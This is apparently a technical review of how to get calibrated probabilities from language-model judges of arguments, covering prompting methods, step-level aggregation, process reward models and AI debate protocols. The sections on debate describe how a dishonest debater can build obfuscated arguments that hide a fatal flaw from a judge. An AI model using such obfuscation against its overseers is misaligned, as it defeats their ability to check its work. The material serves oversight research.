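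1. Three calls write a counterargument, an explanation of the text and a statement of the arguer's goal.
2. Three calls turn each of these into a question, such as "How does the counterargument challenge the assumption that all girls like Starbucks?"
3. Three calls name the type of fallacy, each with one of the questions in the prompt. The token probabilities of the label give a confidence.
4. A final call sees all three questions, ranked by confidence, and names the fallacy.

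GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on one of the five datasets and from 40% to 49% on another. Jeong and colleagues studied calibration with the older GPT-3.5 by plotting its confidence against its accuracy. The ranked combination was the best calibrated, followed by the explanation question, the goal question and the counterargument question. Even the combination was somewhat overconfident. Part of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy.

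The counterargument did worst, which is surprising because overconfident people are usually advised to consider the other side. One reason may be that a counterargument often addresses the topic instead of the reasoning. For a text claiming that global droughts show no trend, the counterargument question introduced regional differences and data manipulation, and GPT-4 changed a correct label to "cherry picking". The other two questions led to the same mistake.

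These results don't transfer directly to a judge that has to decide whether there is a flaw at all. Jeong and colleagues asked for the type of fallacy, and in their first prompts they told the model that the text contained one. A judge given that instruction would probably find flaws in sound arguments too. Hsiao's prompt, which has the judge argue for both verdicts before choosing, is neutral between them and needs only one call.

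### Rating "flawed" and "sound" separately

A model may give high confidence to a claim simply because the claim is in the prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about a person named Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate query, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

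Their method, DINCO, has the model generate alternatives to its answer and rate each in a separate call. It then divides the confidence in the answer, c₀, by the total:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ w_i c_i)

Here c_i is the confidence in alternative i. The weight w_i is smaller if the alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. With only the two birth years, the result is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. DINCO averages this result with the share of sampled answers that match the original.

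| Method | Qwen3 8B, trivia: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, harder facts: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability that the answer is right | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | | | 0.161 | 0.605 |

On the trivia questions, even 100 samples did not match DINCO with five samples and five alternatives. But when token probabilities were unavailable, as they are with a commercial judge that returns only text, DINCO was better calibrated than sampling but much worse at ranking answers (last row).

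For a judge of arguments, the alternatives are already known. One call asks for the probability a that the argument contains a flaw, and another asks for the probability b that it contains none. The normalised probability of a flaw is

p = a / (a + b)

If the judge gives 60% to a flaw and 80% to no flaw, p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.80), or 0.43. Using only the first answer would have given 0.60, and using only the second would have given 0.20. DINCO leaves totals below 1 unchanged because its list of alternatives may omit the right answer. "Flawed" and "sound" cover every case, so it makes sense to normalise low totals here too.

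The correction assumes that suggestibility inflates both numbers by the same factor. If a judge is more easily led to approve than to reject, p will still be too low. The correction also doesn't help with a judge that writes 5% and 95% for every argument, because these numbers already add up to 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested factual answers and claims in biographies, so the correction's value for judging arguments is unknown.

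### Checking that the two answers add up

The same pair of questions tests the model's consistency without labels, since the probabilities of a flaw and of no flaw must sum to 1. The questions should go in separate calls, because a model given both in one prompt can simply subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this test on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The 160 items were pairs of sentences and medical research questions, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

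| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |

The label closest to judging an argument was "entailment", which means the second sentence follows from the first. Qwen3.8's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Someone who asked only the first question would infer an 89% chance that the second sentence didn't follow, compared with 42% from the second question.

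Such sums also set a minimum for the calibration error, much as the debaters' bets did. If the answers to both questions were calibrated, their averages would sum to 1. Qwen3.8's token probabilities summed to 0.264 less than 1 on average, so the ECEs for the two questions must add up to at least 0.264, whatever the right labels are.

Passing the test proves much less, because a judge that always writes 50% passes, and so does one that confidently makes the same mistake in both answers. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-5's answers to such pairs summed to almost exactly 1, so the check may catch few errors in strong models. Jev did worse when there were more alternatives. When asked about the three labels separately, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average.

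### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several probabilities at once takes fewer calls than repeating the question. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) compared asking directly for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates and taking their weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and had a weighted average of 1.925%, close to its direct answer of 2%.

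The model writes all five estimates in one reply, with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent samples. Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, covering biases such as anchoring on an irrelevant number and neglecting base rates. Only 11 confirmed the predicted direction, and only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. In that case the extra estimates made gpt-oss-120b worse, moving its probability further from 100% for an event it had been told had happened.

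A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Some of its questions had a computable answer, such as the chance of an illness after a positive test. Asking for weights raised the three error measures by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 percentage points. With the same five estimates, using a weighted average instead of a plain one changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Asking for weights therefore made the estimates themselves worse. Asking the model to work through the calculation briefly nearly eliminated the error, so a judge's extra tokens are probably more useful for checking the argument than for listing more probabilities.

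### Confidence from the structure of one analysis

A judge that writes out its checks may reveal doubt in them even when its verdict sounds certain. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, use this to compute a confidence from a single reply. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims in a text, check each against a source document and then give a verdict. Software extracts three main signals from the reply:

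- step-verdict alignment, the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict
- claim-level margin, the share of claims on the majority side
- evidence grounding, the share of quoted text that really appears in the source.

A logistic regression combines these with simple counts, such as the number of hedging words, to predict whether the verdict is right. Fitting it requires labelled examples.

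With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.717 for checking news summaries, 0.737 for general facts and 0.910 for scientific claims. The token probability of the verdict was of little use, as it was above 0.999 in almost every case. A method that sampled five lines of reasoning scored 0.652 on summaries and 0.582 on facts, compared with 0.667 and 0.737 for VERDI on the same examples. Results were weaker with three Qwen3.5 models, at 0.56 to 0.70.

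These scores don't all come from contradictions in the reasoning. On general facts, counting words such as "not" and "never" gave an AUROC of 0.718, nearly as high as the full method. The count may mainly separate "supported" verdicts from "refuted" ones, which would help if the judge was wrong more often on one type of verdict.

In most of the tests, the judge compared a text with a source, but in one of the company's internal tests it assessed whether statements were logically plausible. On that test, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.765 and an ECE of 0.032 with GPT-5.4-mini. The judge was right 94.5% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 94.5% would also have produced a low ECE.

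The alignment signal would need a different definition for arguments, because a single false step is enough to make an argument flawed. Suppose a judge approves steps 1 and 3 of the divisibility argument and notes that step 2 fails for 6. Two of its three conclusions agree with "sound" and only one agrees with "flawed", so the right verdict can look less consistent than the wrong one. If the judge also approves step 2, its analysis contains no contradiction for VERDI to find.

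### A critic before a weak judge

A second model can point out a flaw that the judge would overlook every time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right.

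The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, compared with when the judge was given only the defence. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
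| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, which made the judge better at assessing answers without a critic.

In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. A one-sided defence gives the judge reasons to accept any answer, right or wrong, whereas the critic gave the judge something specific to check when the answer was wrong. The critic was also free to agree, and its mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, not invented objections, so the judge rejected few additional right answers.

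In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a problem about building a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The proposed program rejected only sums below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, n = 3 with a sum of 3, the judge confirmed that the minimum there is 5 and rejected the program.

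Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the objections itself. In one failure, the critic correctly said that a program broke at n = 0, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain. This judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of them with one. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings of critic and judge.

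Further rounds of rebuttal did not help. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round helped more when the judge was weaker.

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts, not probabilities, but when a judge accepts fewer flawed arguments, its acceptance is stronger evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose half of the arguments are flawed and a judge accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. If a critic reduces the 30% to 21%, the chance that an accepted argument is flawed falls from 25% to 19%.

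The labels recorded only whether the final program or grid was right. In pilot debates on mathematics, a valid objection to a step therefore did not show that the answer was wrong. A critic may be more useful to a judge of arguments, because the false step is what that judge needs to detect.

### The cost in model calls

The counts below are for judging one existing argument.

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
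| Ten sampled verdicts | 10 |
| One prompt that argues for both verdicts | 1 |
| Counterargument, explanation and goal, ranked | 10 |
| Separate ratings of "flawed" and "sound" | 2 |
| The same ratings averaged with five sampled verdicts | 7 |
| Five estimates in one reply | 1 |
| VERDI | 1, plus labelled examples for fitting |
| One critique, then a verdict | 2 |
| Two-round debate, then a verdict | 5 or more |

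A call that produces pages of reasoning before a verdict takes far more computation than one that returns only a rating. DINCO used 32% more computation than sampling at the same nominal budget of ten calls, because the model had to write each alternative and then rate it.

The first few samples matter most. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 90% took about three verdicts, and 95% took eleven. These figures measure stability, not correctness, but Radharapu and colleagues also found that the calibration error of most judges was lowest at about ten runs. Stopping early on easy cases further reduces the number of samples needed. When Ding simulated stopping as soon as the answers agreed clearly enough, the average number of samples fell from 50 to about 20, and the majority answers were no less accurate.

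## How should doubts about single steps be combined?

If a judge rates the steps of an argument one by one, the ratings must then be combined into a probability for the whole argument. Multiplying them is correct only if each rating is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are right. Even then, rating errors that are negligible for one step become large over a long argument. An argument can also be certain to contain a flaw even though each step, taken alone, is probably right.

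### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and is sound only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the chance that the argument is sound is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If errors always occur together, so that one wrong step means they are all wrong, the chance is 98%. If no two errors ever occur together, the 20 chances of 2% add up to a 40% chance of a flaw, which leaves 60%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that these are the limits for any kind of dependence, where p_i is the chance that step i is right:

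1 − Σ_i (1 − p_i) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ the smallest p_i

| Chance that each of 20 steps is right | Errors never coincide | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40% | 54% | 97% |
| 98% | 60% | 67% | 98% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

A judge that gives every step 99% when 98% would be calibrated has an ECE of only 0.01 on single steps. If errors are independent, its probability for a whole 20-step argument is 82% instead of 67%, an error of 15 points. Over 60 steps, it would be 55% instead of 30%. A tester would need about 750 labelled steps to measure a rate of 98% to within one point, so a one-point error per step can easily go unnoticed. Many models also can't express the difference, because they write only a few round numbers. A judge that writes 95% for each of 20 steps implies 36% for the argument, and one that writes 100%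 implies certainty.

Errors in yes-or-no verdicts on steps accumulate in the same way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that a judge with a 0.1% chance of wrongly faulting each sound step would pass 94% of sound 60-step proofs. With a 1% chance, it would pass only 55%. A judge that rejects an argument whenever it faults a step is therefore more likely to reject a sound argument the longer the argument is.

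### Right, or right given the earlier steps

There is a product that is exact whatever the dependence between errors:

P(all right) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(n | 1, …, n − 1)

Here P(3 | 1, 2) is the chance that step 3 is right given that steps 1 and 2 are. Multiplying P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on gives the same result only in special cases, such as when the steps are independent. For this reason, *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) treats the product as an approximation when it multiplies a model's confidence in each condition behind an answer. It warns that multiplying can count the same doubt twice when conditions overlap.

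Multiplying the probabilities for single steps can greatly underestimate the chance that an argument is sound, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated on single steps. Suppose 80% of arguments contain no errors, while in the other 20% each step independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. Averaged over all arguments, a step is right 98% of the time, so a judge that can't tell the two kinds of argument apart is calibrated if it gives 98% for every step. Multiplying over 20 steps gives 67%, but 82% of the arguments are sound (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9²⁰). The product is too low because each step that turns out to be right makes it more likely that the argument is of the error-free kind. Given that all earlier steps are right, the chance that the next one is right rises from 98% at step 1 to 99.7% at step 20, and multiplying these conditional chances gives 82%.

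A prompt should therefore include the question "Assuming that steps 1 to 6 are right, how likely is step 7 to be right?" This wording also keeps a judge from counting one mistake against several steps. In the divisibility argument, step 3 follows from step 2, so doubt about step 2 should lower the rating for step 2, and step 3 should still get nearly 100%.

If a judge can only give an upper limit on each step's conditional chance of error, the sum of those limits is an upper limit on the chance that the argument contains a flaw. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves such a bound, without assuming independence, for a process that chooses each step based on the earlier ones. With twenty steps and a limit of 2% on each, the chance of a flaw is at most 40%. This limit is safe to use when deciding whether to check an argument, but it isn't a calibrated probability.

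These products give the chance that an argument fails only when every step is necessary, as in most short proofs. Some arguments still hold when a step is false, as most of the right answers with a false step did in the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues.

### Asking where the first error is

A judge can avoid the multiplication by assigning a probability to each possible location of the first error and to "no error", so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the divisibility argument, it might give 1% to step 1, 60% to step 2, 4% to step 3 and 35% to no error. The probability of a flaw is then 65%. The conditional probabilities follow from the same four numbers. For example, the probability that step 3 is wrong given that steps 1 and 2 are right is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.35), or about 10%.

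Asking about the first error also avoids an ambiguity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that once one step is wrong, it may be unclear what counts as a correct later step.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, put this question to their company's model, FxAI-DM, which returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They tested it on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The score combines how often a model finds the first error with how often it passes solutions that have none. FxAI-DM scored 0.772, compared with 0.722 for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, the model the company built FxAI-DM from, scored 0.682, so size alone doesn't explain the result. FxAI-DM's result is more encouraging than the attempts to locate a point of no return from hidden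 states, though the tasks differ.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor asked FxAI-DM a different question, whether a solution's final answer was right, its probabilities were too high on hard problems, even after a correction fitted on 1,024 labelled answers. On problems that the solver mostly failed, the probabilities averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

### People who saw one step at a time

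Ought, a research organisation, ran an early test of step-by-step judging with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Participants who had not read the review each saw one step in isolation and rated, from 0% to 100%, how likely its claim was given the evidence. When rating the main claim, they had to assume that all the subclaims were true, so they were answering the conditional question.

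Ought accepted a claim only if every step's rating passed a cut-off, rather than multiplying the ratings. This judges an argument by its weakest step, which sets the upper limit in the inequality above, so the rule is the most optimistic one possible if the ratings are accurate. Multiplying ratings as noisy as these would have been too harsh, since four sound steps rated at 70% each give only 24%.

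The analysis covered 49 arguments with 207 steps. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. With so few arguments, the real accuracy could be from about 55% to 80%. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the results. With less favourable settings, which used the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step and a cut-off of 50%, accuracy was 59%.

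Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and their average rating was usually above 50% even for false claims. In eight of the false arguments that passed, participants had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. Judging steps in isolation caused other mistakes. One argument falsely claimed that a film featured high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The review made clear elsewhere that they were adults, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation could show this. A model that rates one step at a time should therefore see the whole argument, not just the step and its premises.

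### What a process reward model estimates

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, and developers often use one to choose among another model's attempts at a problem. These scores are not always the step probabilities that the arithmetic needs, because the term "process reward model" covers models that estimate different quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines the score as the chance that a step is correct. Others define it as the chance that a solution continued from that point will end in the right answer. Researchers can estimate the second without human graders by continuing the solution from that point many times and counting the right answers, as Subhnil and colleagues did.

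A model can be likely to succeed after a false step and unlikely to succeed after a sound one. In the divisibility argument, step 2 is false, but a continuation from there will almost certainly reach the true conclusion. On a hard olympiad problem, a model may write a sound first step and still have only a 5% chance of solving the problem.

Success scores also shouldn't be multiplied, because each one already estimates the chance that the whole solution reaches the right answer. If the score stays at 0.9 for 20 steps, the final estimate is still 0.9. Multiplying the scores would give 0.12, because it would count the same doubt 20 times.

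In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how well process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. They had six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters solve mathematics problems, then compared the reward model's score after each step with the share of continuations from that point that ended correctly. The main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, usually overestimated the chance of success, especially when the solver was weak or the problems were hard. For one solver on AIME, a difficult competition, overestimates accounted for 97% of the total squared error.

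To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's output layer with one that gives several estimates of the success rate, such as a low, a middle and a high one. They trained it by quantile regression on 500 problems. For an estimate r, a measured success rate p and a chosen quantile β, the penalty is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the best estimate is a low one that the true success rate exceeds about 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, both errors count equally, and the best estimate is the median. The table compares the ECE of the original scores with that of the corrected medians.

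| Model solving the problems | MATH500, original | MATH500, corrected | AIME, original | AIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The smallest error in the table is the weakest evidence for the correction, because Llama 3.2 1B solves only about 0.4% of the AIME problems and a score of zero for everything would probably have had a similar ECE. The other AIME results are better evidence, because the correction was fitted on easier problems. Simpler methods that adjust only the score, such as changing the temperature, did worse on AIME. They adjust equal scores in the same way, while the new output layer can also use information about the problem in the reward model's hidden states.

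The overestimates matter when the score is used to set the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes about log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 21 for p = 0.2 and 1 for p = 0.99. With the original scores, Llama 3.2 1B made barely more than one attempt per problem on MATH500, and its accuracy was 23%. With the corrected low estimates, it made about 41 attempts on average and reached 46%, close to the 48% it achieved with 64 attempts on every problem.

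Part of the overestimation in these results may come from reading a score for soundness as a probability of eventual success, so the results don't show that process reward models overstate how often steps are sound. The original score doesn't depend on which model will continue the solution, and a sound opening step deserves a high score for soundness even if a weak model is likely to fail later. Correcting the score towards eventual success could make it worse for judging a finished argument, because it would lower the scores of sound steps in hard proofs. A correction for that purpose should use labels that record whether each step is sound.

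### A correction by optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) presents another correction with the same target. Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so its estimate of the 80% quantile can fall below its estimate of the 70% quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. The paper instead uses optimal transport, which maps one probability distribution onto another with the least total movement of probability. The map depends on the reward model's hidden states and produces a full distribution of likely success rates, in which a higher quantile never has a lower value.

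With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the method cut the ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. But the comparison favours the new method, because Ma and colleagues used the mean of its distribution and the median from quantile regression. Both the Brier score and ECE are suited to means, which differ from medians when success rates are skewed. They also used their own version of quantile regression, not the model that Park and colleagues had trained. The papers report different AIME errors for the DeepSeek solver's uncorrected scores (0.77 and 0.51), so it is unclear which method is better.

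Errors on hard problems remained large after the correction. For the DeepSeek solver on AIME, the ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.42. The MATH500 results are a weaker test because they include problems used in training. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't repair a reward model that ranks solutions badly. With another reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the correction worsened one solver's Brier score on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

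### When every step looks fine

Better calibration on single steps doesn't help much when an argument's author has spread the doubt in small amounts over many steps. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They were testing debate as a way to supervise AI, with people in the role of the models. Two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, broke their answers to a physics question into smaller claims. The debate then followed one disputed claim at a time until it was simple enough for a less expert judge. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't tell which step contained the error.

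A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and an opponent who could reliably say which claim is false could find them.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for arguing for any false claim F. The arguer picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the implication is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false, so exactly one of the two is false. The arguer can then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and each is 97% likely to be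 true.

Multiplying these chances gives a (31/32)³² = 36% probability that all the claims are true, even though the argument is certainly flawed. This is the worst case of the inequality at the start, because the errors never coincide and the 32 small doubts add up to 1. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer, zero, because if 31 of the claims are true, the last must be false. But a judge can only know this if it has another reason to think F is false. Barnes and Christiano proposed conditional probabilities for such dependent claims, but still had no solution to the obfuscation problem.

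Rejecting every long argument that has small doubts about its steps would also reject good ones. In the honest arguments that were drawn up, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. That level of confidence was considered probably unreasonable to expect. Good and flawed long arguments look almost the same to the judge, because nearly every step that anyone checks is correct in both.

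### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier debate protocols, the critic had to find the false claim. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the critic, an estimator called Bob, only has to give reasonable probabilities, and the prover, Alice, has to find fault with them. This protocol is mainly designed for training, unlike the debates that Elasky and colleagues showed to a weak judge.

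1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the current claim.
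4. If Alice said "too low", her expected reward is the new probability minus the old one, times the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", the reward is zero. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for it, at a higher stake.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probability.

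Suppose the correct answer is yes. Alice says yes, but Bob gives it a probability of only 40%. Alice says "too low" and offers her subclaims. If Bob's probabilities for them imply 70%, she gains 0.3 times the stake. He can avoid this loss by rating the subclaims low enough to imply 40%, but then he must be wrong about at least one of them, and Alice picks the one where he is furthest from the truth. Eventually, either Bob's probabilities are inconsistent with each other or one of them conflicts with the human judgment.

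Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and no chance to all ten being true, so he is right about the main claim without having found the error. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she gains nothing on average by saying that Bob's probability is too high or too low.

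The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong conclusion is then at most ρ × ε, however the errors coincide. For a proof with 20 necessary steps, ρ is 20, so a 2% chance of error in each step can cause up to a 40% chance of a wrong conclusion, as in the earlier worst case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4, and a 2% chance of error in each study can cause at most an 8% chance of a wrong conclusion.

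Stability limits how small Bob can make each error when he spreads a false doubt over many steps. He can lower the probability of a sound 20-step proof to 60% by taking two percentage points off each step, and Alice can then expose only a two-point error. To cast the same doubt on the majority claim, he has to be wrong by at least ten points about some study. The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the shrinking errors.

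Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the debate. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that takes not much more computation than hers and limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit applies even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so answering correctly is her best strategy if she has stable arguments for the right answers.

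The proof builds Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that such a Bob exists but not that training would find him. His computation also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The result concerns average payoffs, so it doesn't guarantee a correct probability for any single argument.

Bob also needs abilities similar to Alice's. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide the flaw from a similar model, but that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. A judge that reads a stronger model's proof is often in Bob's position.

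The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models. Among other things, it suggests having two models read an argument step by step and comparing the token probabilities they give to each claim. This would be easy to try on a judge.

### Which arguments are stable?

Beth Barnes objected in the same comments that the protocol leaves out the arguments that caused the problem. She understood the 2025 definition of stability to exclude "any argument structure where errors can accumulate", such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She praised the technical work, but did not think it solved the original examples or should much change people's views of how serious obfuscation is. She had always thought the difficulty was telling good long arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge that only had to be safe could ignore both.

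Irving agreed with her overall assessment and called for more experiments with people and better datasets. He added that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must know how to answer the subclaims.

The 2026 paper corrects an error in the earlier version's main theorem. The error came from defining stability with conditional probabilities. The new definition still allows proofs, because ρ can be as large as the number of steps, but it offers no advantage for them. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels and 20 subclaims per claim, this is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 8,000 if every subclaim is necessary, the same number as for checking branches at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate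 for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Several pieces of evidence are worth less than they seem if they aren't independent. The 2025 version obtained stable arguments by taking a majority over independent pieces of evidence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that a human judge may not be able to tell whether the pieces really are independent. A later forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out the effect of a shared blind spot. If eleven pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all eleven rely on the same source and are wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces that rely on that source doesn't help. Checking the pieces one at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because each piece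 has the same error rate in both.

The 2026 version drops the majority construction, and its definition of stability allows errors to coincide in any way. Suppose eleven pieces all support a true claim and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. In the worst case, exactly six are wrong whenever any are, and the majority is wrong about 18% of the time (11 × 0.1 / 6). A judge that combines separate lines of evidence faces the same range, and knowing only how often each piece is wrong doesn't narrow it.

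## Can an internal signal be turned into a calibrated probability?

With enough labelled arguments, a developer can turn any score that ranks arguments well, such as a probe's output or a token probability, into a calibrated probability for similar arguments. The developer can also train the model to state that probability itself. On unfamiliar arguments, both methods often give probabilities that are far off, sometimes even when the ranking is still good.

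### Fitting a correction

A recalibration method learns a function from a judge's raw scores to probabilities. Let p be the raw probability of a flaw and s = ln(p / (1 − p)) its log odds. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns log odds back into a probability. The common methods are:

- temperature scaling, σ(s / T)
- logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, σ(As + B)
- isotonic regression, which uses whichever step function best fits the labels without ever falling as s rises.

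The usual way to fit Platt scaling is to choose the parameters A and B that make the labels of held-out examples most probable (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, 2026).

Suppose a lenient judge gives 100 labelled arguments a 10% chance of a flaw, and 50 of them are flawed. It gives another 100 arguments a 50% chance, and 75 of those are flawed. The log odds of 10% and 50% are −2.20 and 0, but they should be 0 and 1.10, the log odds of 50% and 75%. Platt scaling corrects them by multiplying the raw log odds by A = 0.5 and adding B = 1.10. The same correction would turn a raw 1% into 23%, but that is a guess, because no labelled argument had a score near 1%.

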